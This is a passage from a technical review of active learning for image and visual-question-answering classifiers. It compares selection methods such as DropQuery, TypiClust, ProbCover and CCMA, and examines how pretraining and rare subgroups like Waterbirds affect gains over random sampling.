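Margin sampling needed clustering less. On CIFAR-100 it beat random sampling without clustering, by 5.4 points at 200 labels and 1.4 at 1,600, and clustering added a further 7.9 and 0.9 points. Its batches were probably more varied even without clustering, because 100 classes form 4,950 pairs and any pair can produce a near-tie. The choice between two very similar uncertainty scores can therefore determine whether active learning appears to work.

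Clustering removes near-copies, but labelling the image nearest each centre also favours typical images over odd ones, which may account for some of the improvement. PowerBALD is a useful check because it adds randomness to BALD's choices instead of clustering them. On Food101, with an average of eight labels per class, BALD reached 74.2%, random sampling 83.8% and PowerBALD 85.6%. Breaking up the top-ranked batch was again enough to beat random sampling, although the added randomness may also have helped by avoiding collective outliers.

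Choosing varied examples is not enough on its own. Core-set selection, which spreads its choices as widely as possible, reached only 73.4% in the same test.

### DropQuery

Gupte and colleagues combined a clustered start, uncertainty and varied batches in a method called DropQuery. If $B$ is the number of labels per round, it works as follows:

1. Divide the whole pool into $B$ clusters, label the image nearest each centre, and train the linear classifier.
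2. Make three copies of each unlabelled image's feature vector, and set a random 75% of the numbers in each copy to zero.
3. Classify the original vector and the copies. If at least two of the three copies receive a different class from the original, add the image to a shortlist.
4. Divide the shortlist into $B$ clusters and label the image nearest each centre.
5. Retrain the classifier on all the labels and return to step 2.

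Images near the boundary between two classes tend to change predicted class when part of their feature vector is missing, so the shortlist contains the uncertain ones. The shortlist shrinks as the classifier improves. On CIFAR-100, it held 22% of the pool in the second round, 9% in the fourth and 6% in the sixteenth. DropQuery is not very sensitive to the number of copies, which is useful when there are too few labels to set some aside for tuning.

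The next table separates the benefit of the clustered start from the benefit of the later choices on CIFAR-100.

| Labels | Random sampling, random start | Random sampling, clustered start | DropQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.0 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| 200 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 83.5 |
| 400 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| 800 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| 1,600 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 91.5 |

At 200 labels, DropQuery was 19.0 points more accurate than ordinary random sampling. The clustered start accounts for 13.6 of those points and the second batch for the other 5.4. At 1,600 labels, the advantage was 2.3 points, all of it from the later choices.

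DropQuery's advantage in accuracy points shrank because the learning curve flattened, but the proportion of labels it saved stayed about the same. Random sampling needed 800 labels to reach 86.0% and 2,000 to reach 89.8%. DropQuery needed just under 300 for the first and between 700 and 800 for the second, a label efficiency of about 2.7 in both cases. On the other datasets, label efficiency at the accuracy random sampling reached after 20 rounds was about 1.6 (Food101), 1.8 (ImageNet-100) and 2.1 (DomainNet-Real).

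DropQuery was significantly better than random sampling in about 91% of rounds across eight experiments on everyday photographs. But on Places365, a set of about 1.8 million photographs of scenes, DropQuery led by 10.4 points after two rounds and trailed by 0.2 after twenty, with 7,300 labels. Accuracy was then only 45%, so the classifier still had much room to improve.

Results on medical images varied more. On photographs of skin lesions, where the rarest class is about a hundredth as common as the most common one, DropQuery's final accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 62.0% for random sampling. On tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, DropQuery's was 66.0%, compared with 73.6% for random sampling. The tissue dataset has only two classes, so the final classifiers were trained on only 40 labels, and DropQuery's accuracy had a standard deviation of seven points across runs.

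Gupte and colleagues expected label propagation to help but left it out. This technique extends each label to similar unlabelled images and trains on those as well. Adding it to DropQuery from a random start raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.1% to 53.3% at 100 labels, but lowered it from 81.0% to 79.2% at 200. They suggest that when a label is extended from an uncertain image, which lies near a class boundary, it often ends up on images from a different class.

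### Typical or uncertain examples

DropQuery selects uncertain images from the second round onwards. Hacohen and colleagues argue that uncertain examples are the right choice only when the labeling budget is large, and that typical examples are better when it is small.

Their argument starts from a simplified learner that faces an easy region of the data and a hard one. A fraction $p$ of the examples is in the easy region, and labels in one region teach nothing about the other. Let $E(n)$ be the error in the easy region after $n$ labels there. The error in the hard region is $E(\alpha n)$, so a small $\alpha$ means that labels there have less effect. Random sampling divides $m$ labels in proportion to the size of the regions, which gives a total error of

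$$p\,E(pm) + (1-p)\,E\big(\alpha(1-p)m\big)$$

An extra label reduces this error by about $-p\,E'(pm)$ in the easy region and by about $-\alpha(1-p)\,E'(\alpha(1-p)m)$ in the hard region, where $E'$ is the slope of the error curve. The best place for the next label is the region with the larger reduction.

Hacohen and colleagues illustrate this with $E(n) = e^{-n}$, $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The two reductions are then $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$ and $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$. At $m = 1$, a label in the easy region reduces error about 18 times as much as one in the hard region. At $m = 10$, the easy region is almost fully learned, and a label in the hard region reduces error about 60 times as much as one in the easy region. The two reductions are equal at $m \approx 4.7$. The units of $m$ depend on how quickly the learner improves and do not correspond to single images.

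They prove that the preference changes in this direction for any learner whose error falls fast enough, given some technical conditions. A pair of linear classifiers meets the requirement if each works on cleanly separable classes. They also show that the most common kinds of example form the easier region for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example, which is why they choose typical examples when labels are scarce.

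In their experiments with one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat every other method, and the others did about as well as random sampling or worse. TypiClust's gain was largest when models trained on labelled and unlabelled images together, a setting where Chan and colleagues had found little benefit from active learning. With ten labels on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 93.2% with TypiClust and about 54% with random selection. Ten random images contain only six or seven of the ten classes on average, so class coverage again explains a good part of the difference.

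Hacohen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty sampling fails early because a barely trained network estimates its uncertainty badly. They trained a separate network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and used its margins to choose examples for a new network that started with ten labels. Choosing the examples with the smallest margins worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

This is good evidence that hard examples make a poor initial training set. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty in general, because the fully trained network and the new one have high uncertainty on different images. After 50,000 labels, the images that remain uncertain are mostly odd or ambiguous. The new network's epistemic uncertainty would be high for nearly all images, including many ordinary ones that it has not yet learned to recognise.

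Gupte and colleagues tested on DINOv2 features whether the best examples to label switch from typical to uncertain ones as predicted, and reported no sign of it. When both methods started from the same random batch on CIFAR-100, entropy with clustering and dropout already matched TypiClust in the second round. This may be partly because the early learning already happened during pretraining. Hacohen and colleagues say that what counts as a small budget depends on the task. With DINOv2 features, a budget may stop being small after one or two labels per class.

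The two groups also tested different forms of uncertainty sampling. Plain entropy sampling did very badly in the early rounds on DINOv2 features, as Hacohen and colleagues would predict. The version that competed with TypiClust picks the most central image in each cluster of uncertain images, so it favours typical examples to some extent.

The switch also occurs in the other datasets, in a weaker form. On Food101, TypiClust was 8.2 points ahead of the modified entropy method in the second round and 1.3 points behind in the sixteenth. On ImageNet-100 it went from 0.7 points ahead to 0.4 behind, and on DomainNet-Real from 1.2 ahead to 6.2 behind. Strong features seem mainly to make the switch happen earlier, rather than prevent it.

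### Coverage and outliers

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, explain the role of the budget geometrically. Their explanation also accounts for the poor results of core-set selection. Draw a ball of radius $\delta$ around every labelled example in the feature space. The coverage $P(C)$ is the share of the data that falls inside at least one ball. The purity $\pi(\delta)$ is the share of examples whose own ball of radius $\delta$ contains only examples of the same class. For a classifier that copies the nearest label,

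$$\text{error} \le \big(1 - P(C)\big) + \big(1 - \pi(\delta)\big)$$

The proof has two cases. The classifier may misclassify an example outside every ball, which gives the first term. An example inside a ball has a labelled neighbour within distance $\delta$. If the classifier gets that example wrong, its nearest labelled neighbour must belong to another class, so the example's own ball is impure, which gives the second term.

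A larger radius increases coverage but reduces purity. Suppose small balls around ten labeled points cover 60% of the data at 95% purity, so the error is at most 45%. Enlarging the balls until they cover everything might reduce purity to 20%, which would raise the limit to 80%. With thousands of labels, small balls could cover everything at 95% purity, and the limit would fall to 5%.

Core-set selection chooses examples to cover the whole dataset, which makes sense when the labeling budget is large. When the budget is small, most of the selected examples are isolated ones at the edges of the data, because those are the hardest to cover.

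For small budgets, Yehuda and colleagues propose ProbCover, which fixes the radius and tries to cover as much of the data as possible. It picks the example whose ball contains the most uncovered examples, marks those as covered, and repeats. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. To set the radius without labels, the method divides the data into as many clusters as there are classes and takes the largest radius at which 95% of the balls contain examples from only one cluster.

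Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. With 100 labels, ProbCover beat core-set selection. When they added 1,000 labels to a random set of 1,000, ProbCover clearly improved on random sampling, but core-set selection did not. When they added 5,000 labels to a random set of 5,000, core-set selection beat random sampling and ProbCover was the least effective. ProbCover also did much worse when it measured distances between raw pixels instead of learned features.

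In experiments by Gupte and colleagues on DINOv2 features, ProbCover was 11.7 points ahead of random sampling on CIFAR-100 at 200 labels, but level with it at 2,000. On Food101, it finished 2.8 points behind. Once a method has covered the dense regions, it needs another way to find the examples the classifier still gets wrong.

### Better features and better training

If pretraining leaves little to gain from selection, active learning should work better on weaker features. Gupte and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs. Its features capture local detail well but separate the subjects of photographs less clearly than DINOv2's do.

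The table compares random sampling with BADGE because BADGE was the best method overall on the weaker features. It shows the accuracy of random sampling after 20 rounds, in per cent, and the label efficiency of BADGE at that accuracy, estimated by interpolating between the reported rounds.

| Dataset | Random sampling, masked autoencoder | BADGE label efficiency | Random sampling, DINOv2 | BADGE label efficiency |
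|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.1 | 1.1 | 89.8 | 1.8 |
| Food101 | 41.5 | 1.0 | 88.3 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.5 | 1.3 | 93.4 | 1.8 |

BADGE saved a larger share of the labels with the better features, even though random sampling was already far more accurate with them. At least in these experiments, better pretraining helped selection more than it reduced the need for it. The gain in points was sometimes smaller with the better features. On ImageNet-100, BADGE added 3.7 points with the masked autoencoder and 1.2 with DINOv2.

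The weaker features hurt clustering-based methods most. On CIFAR-100, DropQuery finished 3.1 points behind random sampling and TypiClust 5.8 points behind. Clusters in a poor feature space do not match the classes, so an image near the centre of a cluster may not be typical of any class. Anyone using these methods on unusual data, such as microscope images, would first need to check that images with similar features tend to share a label.

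Better training also shrinks the gains from active learning. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) found that published methods beat random sampling only under a fragile combination of experimental conditions. When they tuned the model properly and added strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, every method improved, including random sampling, and the differences between them became negligible. Weakly trained baselines can therefore make a selection method look better than it is.

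In Jukić and Šnajder's experiments with BERT, by contrast, active learning kept its advantage when the model was trained better. Gupte and colleagues trained a classifier on DINOv2 features and regularised it heavily, as Munjal and colleagues advised. The best selection methods still beat random sampling by a clear margin.

Regularisation can also make methods perform equally badly. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) examines cases where margin sampling does worse than random sampling and finds that strong enough regularisation removes the difference but lowers accuracy. In one setting, both methods were close to the 50% error of random guessing between two classes. Equal performance is therefore informative only if the classifier is still learning well.

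### The size of the gains in 2026

*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same procedure and the same DINOv2 model. Its new method, CCMA, also uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

CCMA first clusters the pool and keeps a varied set of candidates. It then narrows each model's prediction for an image to a short list of plausible classes, averaging about three for CLIP and five for the linear classifier. An image scores highly if the two models disagree about these classes or if the classifier's own prediction has high entropy. Disagreement counts for more when CLIP is more confident than the classifier, as it usually is in the early rounds. Finally, CCMA takes the highest-scoring images, 20 times as many as it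 needs, and chooses a batch from them that covers the uncertain parts of the pool.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after 20 rounds, when there were on average 20 labels per class.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Entropy | Margin | BADGE | CCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Food101 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| DomainNet-Real | 82.8 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |

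The best method beat random sampling by 1.8 to 2.7 points and made between a sixth and a fifth fewer errors. Standard deviations across runs for random sampling and CCMA were 0.3 points or less, so these gains are not due to chance. They are about the same size as the gains two years earlier. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare CCMA with DropQuery, but the 2024 experiments tested DropQuery on the same three datasets with the same number of labels. It reached 91.9%, 90.4% and 85.5%, 2.1 to 2.5 points better than random sampling.

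Redundancy still matters for this more elaborate method. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the final step, which keeps the batch varied, CCMA's average accuracy over the whole run on CIFAR-100 fell from about 86% to 81%. How much CLIP helps also depends on the dataset. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, CLIP's predictions soon matched the classifier's on nearly every image, and CCMA was only slightly better than core-set selection and TypiClust.

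Uncertainty herding (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2025) is meant to spare users from deciding whether a budget is small or large. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it spreads its choices widely when labels are scarce and gradually shifts towards choosing purely by uncertainty as labels accumulate. A gradual shift fits the DINOv2 results, in which TypiClust lost its early lead at a different point on each dataset.

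Methods with more settings are harder to rely on. For random sampling, entropy, margin and BADGE, the results of Gupte and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues agree to within 0.3 points after 20 rounds. For ProbCover they differ by two to four points, with the newer experiments showing better results on Food101 and worse results on the other two datasets. Gupte and colleagues noticed that ProbCover improved when they lowered its purity threshold, but a practitioner would have no spare labels to find this out.

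Margin sampling has no such setting and needs neither clustering nor a second model. After 20 rounds, it achieved roughly 70% to 80% of CCMA's gain over random sampling on all three datasets. It is weak in the early rounds, and on Food101 it still trailed random sampling at an average of four labels per class.

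## Experiments that switch pretraining on and off

A benchmark that starts every method from a pretrained model can show whether active learning beats random sampling on such models, but not whether pretraining is the reason when it doesn't. Testing that requires training the same network twice on the same task, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and comparing active learning with random sampling each time. Of the two main studies that did this, one found that pretraining removed most of the benefit of active learning, and the other found that active learning helped only pretrained models.

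### Smaller gains on CIFAR

In *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning*, Chan, Li and Oymak (2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the pretrained runs, the network first learned from the same datasets' photographs without their labels, through contrastive learning. It saw altered copies of each photograph and learned to give copies of the same photograph similar feature vectors and copies of different photographs dissimilar ones.

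The experiments compared random sampling with core-set selection and VAAL, a method that trains a second network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones and selects the images that look least like the labelled set. The table gives the accuracy of random sampling in per cent and the gain over it, in percentage points, from the better active method in each case.

| Dataset and labels | Random sampling, no pretraining | Best active gain | Random sampling, pretrained | Best active gain |
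|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 65.6 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 150 | 32.9 | 2.6 | 74.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 40.9 | 3.6 | 76.7 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 29.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,500 | 23.3 | 3.2 | 42.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 33.2 | 2.8 | 49.1 | 1.2 |

Active learning's gain over random sampling was smaller with pretraining in every row. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, that gain fell from 3.6 points to 0.7, while pretraining alone added 36 points.

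The loss of advantage is less clear when measured in labels, because the pretrained network's learning curve is flatter. Label efficiency can be roughly estimated by interpolating between the budgets in the table, which gives only three points per curve. On CIFAR-10, it was about 1.8 without pretraining and 1.7 with it at 40 labels, and about 1.2 without and 1.4 with at 150 labels. Efficiency clearly fell with pretraining only on CIFAR-100, from about 1.4 to 1.1 at 400 labels and from 1.2 to 1.1 at 1,500.

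The results are also noisy. Chan and colleagues averaged over only two pretraining runs and did not report how much individual results varied. They also give two different accuracies, 24.9% and 29.2%, for the same network without pretraining, which learned from 1,500 random CIFAR-100 labels and from its own predictions on the other images. The better active method reached 26.6%, which is either 1.7 points above random sampling or 2.6 points below it, depending on which figure is correct.

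Adding FixMatch, a method that also trains on unlabelled images, almost eliminated the gain. FixMatch teaches the classifier to give a heavily altered copy of an image the same label as a mildly altered one. With pretraining, FixMatch and 250 randomly chosen labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.9%, slightly higher than the 94.7% from training on every label, so no selection method could have added much. On CIFAR-100, the same combination with 2,500 labels was still nine points below full training, which left room for active learning to help, but both active methods were more than a point worse than random sampling.

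Chan and colleagues attribute the pattern to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Active learning helped most when the network saw only crops and mirror images, less after contrastive pretraining, which alters images more, and hardly at all with FixMatch, which alters them most. Training on altered copies draws images of the same class together in the feature space, so labeling any one of them can help the network classify many others. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the strength of the alterations on its own. The gains would shrink in the same order if active learning helped less as accuracy rose.

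In their experiment, core-set selection and VAAL both chose examples using the pretrained network's features, apparently even when the classifier started from random weights. The comparison therefore tests whether a pretrained classifier has less need of well-chosen labels, but it can't show whether pretraining improves the choices.

### The effect of a larger budget

Perhaps 250 labels are too few for active learning to help. In *Reducing Label Effort*, Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of label budgets, from 0.1% of CIFAR-10 to about half of it. They pretrained a network on the unlabelled images, froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from scratch.

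Random sampling did better than active learning when fewer than 500 images, or 1% of the total, had labels. Above that, active learning did better on the pretrained network, but without pretraining it did better only after 10% of the images had labels. Pretraining thus made active learning useful with about a tenth as many labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining removes active learning's advantage.

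However, Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues found that active learning gave a pretrained network only a small advantage on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and that pretraining saved far more labels than active learning did. Entropy sampling did better on the pretrained features than core-set selection and VAAL, the only two methods that Chan and colleagues tried. Switching pretraining on also meant freezing the network, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

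An earlier study, *Rethinking deep active learning* (2019), tested sampling methods with pretraining, with training on unlabelled images, with both, and with neither. With 100 new CIFAR-10 labels per round, using both helped random sampling more than it helped any active method, by about 15 points. Here too, making better use of the unlabelled images narrowed the gap between random sampling and the active methods.

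*Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) adds little on this question. It used active learning on Tiny ImageNet with a pretrained network and with the same network started from random weights, and final accuracy differed by less than one point. The paper describes no random sampling for these runs, so the result shows how much pretraining helped but not how much selection did. The method also starts with 10,000 labels, and Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining had mostly gone by the time half the images had labels.

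### Birds on the wrong background

Tamkin and colleagues chose tasks in which ordinary training data leave it unclear what the model should learn. In Waterbirds, the model classifies the bird in a photograph as a landbird or a waterbird. The dataset's creators pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, with 95% of landbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water in the training set. A model could do well on the training set using only the background. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on the wrong background, so the same model would score 50%.

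Only photographs of birds on the wrong background show the model whether the bird or the background determines the label, and random sampling finds few of these photographs. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, and 100 random photographs contain about four landbirds on water and one waterbird on land.

Tamkin and colleagues started with 40 random labels, then repeatedly fine-tuned a pretrained network and labelled the five photographs it was least confident about. They did much the same on three other datasets. In Treeperson, the model predicts whether a photograph contains a person. Most training photographs with people also show buildings, and most without people show trees, but this link is absent from the test set. In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal in a wildlife camera photograph, and the test photographs come from different locations than the training photographs. In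 the Amazon data, the model predicts star ratings for reviewers it has not seen.

| Dataset | Labels added to the starting set | Gain over random sampling, points | Label efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 320 | 11 | 5 |
| iWildCam | 1,456 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Treeperson | 320 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 90 | 1 | 1.3 |

The Waterbirds result does not depend on a lucky choice of starting set. In a smaller experiment with twelve different starting sets and 96 labels in total, uncertainty sampling averaged 85.6% and random sampling 69.9%.

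In the image experiments, uncertainty sampling lost its advantage when the networks started from random weights, and changing the training settings did not restore it. Tamkin and colleagues did not repeat the Amazon experiment without pretraining. On Waterbirds, uncertainty sampling selected many landbirds on water and waterbirds on land for the pretrained networks, but birds of either kind on water for the network without pretraining. Most of those photographs of birds on water give no evidence of whether the label depends on the bird or the background.

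More pretraining data also seemed to help active learning. On iWildCam, active learning did not beat random sampling with a network pretrained on a small version of ImageNet, but it did with two networks pretrained on a much larger version. Those two networks differed in size, but there was no noticeable difference in how much they gained from active learning.

Even with a pretrained network, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling, and sometimes did worse, in preliminary tests on satellite images and images of tissue that may contain tumours. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these images are too different from the pretraining images. Gupte and colleagues' poor results on breast tissue fit this explanation.

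### Telling the bird from the background

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps a network find these photographs by making the relevant attributes linearly separable. An attribute is linearly separable if a flat boundary in the feature space divides the images that have it from those that don't, so a weighted sum of the numbers in an image's feature vector is enough to tell whether the image has the attribute.

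Suppose one direction in the feature space separates landbirds from waterbirds and another separates land from water. A classifier trained almost entirely on photographs in which the bird matches its background relies on both directions, because either one predicts the label in nearly every photograph. For a landbird on land, the two agree and the prediction is confident. For a landbird on water, they conflict and partly cancel, so the photograph falls near the decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling will select it. If the network represents only the background, the landbird on water looks like any other water scene, so uncertainty sampling won't single it out.

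To test this, Tamkin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the networks' features to recognise the four combinations of bird and background. The four were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifiers were right 40% of the time on pretrained features and 31% on features from a network with random weights. Fine-tuning on 60 labels raised these figures only to 42% and 34%.

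So pretraining makes bird and background easier to separate, but at 40% accuracy the separation is far from clean. A plot of the feature space gives some further support, since the first ten photographs selected with the pretrained network lay along the border between landbirds and waterbirds, while those selected without pretraining were scattered. Neither result shows that separability causes the better choices. Showing that would require an experiment that changed how separable the attributes were without changing the rest of the network.

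### Both effects with the same network

Zhan and colleagues included a small experiment in their survey of active learning methods, and found that pretraining had effects in both directions. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on Waterbirds and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. They labelled up to 10,000 digits and 4,000 bird images and ran each experiment three times.

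The top row of the table gives the accuracy of random sampling in per cent, averaged over the whole run. The other rows give each method's difference from random sampling in percentage points.

| Method | MNIST, no pretraining | MNIST, pretrained | Waterbirds, no pretraining | Waterbirds, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 95.7 | 97.7 | 59.5 | 80.7 |
| Entropy | +1.5 | +0.6 | −1.3 | +4.0 |
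| Margin | +1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 | +3.9 |
| BADGE | +1.4 | −1.2 | −1.1 | +3.9 |
| Core-set (greedy) | +1.7 | −2.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| BALD | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −3.0 |

On MNIST, pretraining shrank the gain from every method and turned two of the gains into losses, much as Chan and colleagues found on CIFAR. On Waterbirds, pretraining moved entropy, margin and BADGE from slightly worse than random sampling to clearly better, as Tamkin and colleagues found. The network and the selection methods were the same, so the difference must come from the datasets or from how well the training suited them.

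Their results also reveal a problem with the Waterbirds comparison. Without pretraining, the network reached only 57% even when it trained on every label, hardly better than judging by the background alone. With random sampling it averaged 29% on birds with the wrong background, which implies about 90% on the others. If the network can't learn to recognise the birds from nearly 4,800 labels, it won't learn to from a few hundred, however well chosen. Active learning without pretraining therefore failed partly because the network couldn't learn the task at all, which makes the result weaker evidence about selection than it first appears.

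Some methods still did worse than random sampling on the pretrained network. BALD, which relies on dropout, trailed it by three points, and adding dropout to entropy sampling changed its result from four points ahead of random sampling to 0.7 points behind. On this dataset, the choice between two ways of measuring uncertainty made a bigger difference than the choice between entropy and random sampling.

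### Average accuracy and rare subgroups

The conflict between the two main studies is easier to understand from the way each measured success. In CIFAR-10, every class makes up a tenth of both the pool and the test set. A random sample therefore resembles the test, and each label teaches the model about a kind of image in proportion to how much it counts. Waterbirds breaks this link. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on birds with the usual background and $m$ its accuracy on birds with the wrong one. Its accuracy on the test set, and on new photographs that resemble the pool, would be

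$$\text{test} = 0.5\,a + 0.5\,m \qquad\qquad \text{pool} = 0.95\,a + 0.05\,m$$

If $m$ rises by ten points, the test score rises by five points and the pool score by half a point, because wrong-background birds are ten times as common in the test set as in the pool. When a method seeks out these birds and learns to recognise them, that improvement therefore raises its test score more than its pool score.

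In Zhan and colleagues' pretrained runs, entropy sampling raised $m$ from 63.8% to 71.3%. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 39% to 55%, although the reported spread on these subgroup figures is wide. Accuracy on birds against their usual backgrounds was already about 98%. On a test set that resembled the pool, the four-point gain would have been about 0.9 points, similar to the gains on MNIST and CIFAR.

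The effect is even stronger in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment. Uncertainty sampling raised $m$ by about 25 points but the test score by only 11, which implies that $a$ fell by about three points. If they had tested on photographs like those in the pool, as researchers do with CIFAR, the two changes would have added up to a small loss, and the clearest success for active learning on a pretrained model would have looked like a failure.

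Tamkin and colleagues also varied how rare the informative photographs were. They built versions of Waterbirds in which the share of birds on their usual background ranged from 50% to 95%, keeping the proportions of landbirds and waterbirds fixed. As birds on the unusual background became rarer, random sampling lost far more accuracy than uncertainty sampling, and uncertainty sampling overselected those birds more strongly. This is the best direct evidence for the reconciliation, because the task and the pretrained network stayed the same.

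On this account, pretraining leaves little to gain from choosing among the common cases but helps the model find the unusual ones. Which effect dominates depends on the unusual cases' share of the pool and their weight in the test score.

### Gaps in this explanation

The two main studies reached opposite results, and several differences besides their test sets could have contributed. Chan and colleagues tested core-set selection and VAAL, neither of which uses the classifier's uncertainty, and pretrained on the same small photographs that they later labelled. Tamkin and colleagues used uncertainty sampling in batches of five, which leaves little room for redundancy, and pretrained on millions of other photographs. A cleaner test would run one selection method on one dataset and vary both the pretraining and the rarity of the informative cases. Tamkin and colleagues varied the rarity only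 for pretrained networks.

Active learning can also work without a test set that gives extra weight to rare cases. On CIFAR-100, where the test set resembles the pool, Gupte and colleagues' best method needed well under half as many labels as random sampling. Nor does such a test set guarantee that active learning will work. Tamkin and colleagues' method failed on the tumour and satellite images, which come from a collection built to test models on data that differ from their training set.

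Good features are also not enough for the selector if they describe the wrong thing. Xie, Tomizuka and Zhan (2021), in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning*, used a network pretrained on ImageNet to choose photographs for training an object detector, which has to find every object in a scene. Core-set selection on these features did worse than random sampling, especially with few labels. This held whether the network was pretrained with or without labels, and with two distance measures.

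Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons. A single feature vector for the whole photograph loses the small objects the detector must find. Also, the isolated photographs that core-set selection picks tend to be simple scenes with one distinctive object, because crowded scenes overlap with one another. They had more success with a method that describes each photograph by several local features. For Waterbirds, one vector per photograph was enough because the task depends only on the bird and its background.

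Even a model that finds the rare and difficult cases may not benefit from their labels. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, trained a classifier on frozen features from a network pretrained on ImageNet to sort photographs of the sky into seven types. The rarest type, mixed cloud, makes up 3.5% of the training set and 6.7% of the test set. As on Waterbirds, uncertainty sampling selected more of the rare cases, here mixed-cloud photographs, along with more from two other types that are easy to confuse.

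This time active learning brought only small and inconsistent gains across five runs. Accuracy with random sampling rose from 63.5% with 100 labels to 73.0% with about 4,000, but reached only 73.5% with all 10,000. The frozen features probably don't distinguish these clouds well enough for more labels on the hardest ones to help much. By contrast, a landbird on water is informative because the pretrained features already represent both the bird and the water, and training only has to establish which of them the label refers to.

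## Diagnostic experiments: unlearnable examples and unreliable uncertainty

A learning curve can show that active learning failed, but not whether the model was unable to learn from the difficult examples, as probably happened with the sky photographs, or whether the uncertainty scores picked out the wrong examples. Two studies looked for the cause directly. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) traced one failure to the examples that active learning selected. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) traced another to the uncertainty estimates used to select examples.

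### Questions about photographs

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, and picks an answer from a fixed list. Karamcheti and colleagues used four datasets. VQA-2 has a pool of 400,000 questions written by people, with 3,130 possible answers, and GQA has 900,000 computer-generated questions with 1,842 answers. They made the other two from VQA-2 questions about sports and about food, each with 4,000 to 5,000 questions and 20 answers.

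Karamcheti and colleagues trained five models, ranging from logistic regression to LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images paired with text. All five used pretrained image features. The published version of LXMERT had already been trained on questions from these datasets, so they obtained a copy that had not.

The eight selection methods were random sampling, least confidence, entropy with and without dropout, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection, which measured distances between questions, photographs, or combinations of the two. Each run began with a random sample of 5% to 50% of the pool and added another 10% per round.

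Active learning did no better than random sampling in nearly every combination of query strategy, model and dataset, and sometimes did worse. The one exception was least-confidence sampling with a recurrent network on the two small datasets. That network's training also varied more between runs than any other model's.

Cold start is an unlikely cause, since even 5% of the VQA-2 pool is 20,000 labels. Redundancy is harder to rule out, because each VQA-2 batch contained 40,000 questions and none of the eight methods combined uncertainty with diversity, as BADGE does.

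After training on half of VQA-2, the models gained only 2% in accuracy from the other 200,000 labels. Either they had already learned nearly everything they could from the questions, or they learned nothing from many of them.

### Mapping what a model can learn

To find out which, Karamcheti and colleagues drew dataset maps, a technique that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. A map shows how a model's predictions for each training example change as training proceeds. The model goes through the labelled data $E$ times, and after each pass $e$ it gives some probability $p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the correct answer $y_i$ for example $x_i$. The map plots the average of these probabilities against their standard deviation:

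$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad\qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \mu_i\big)^2}$$

An example with a high average and a small spread is easy, because the model gets it right early and keeps getting it right. A large spread means the model's prediction keeps changing, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that these ambiguous examples help a model reach high accuracy. When both numbers are low, the model gave the correct answer little probability throughout training. In the datasets they mapped, such examples were often mislabelled.

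In the visual question answering datasets, 25% to 30% of the examples fell in this last region, far too many for labelling errors to explain. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 of these examples from VQA-2 and GQA, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, the model had to read text in the photograph or know something the photograph doesn't show, such as what a symbol on a car stands for. In GQA, the questions had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?") or required several steps of reasoning.

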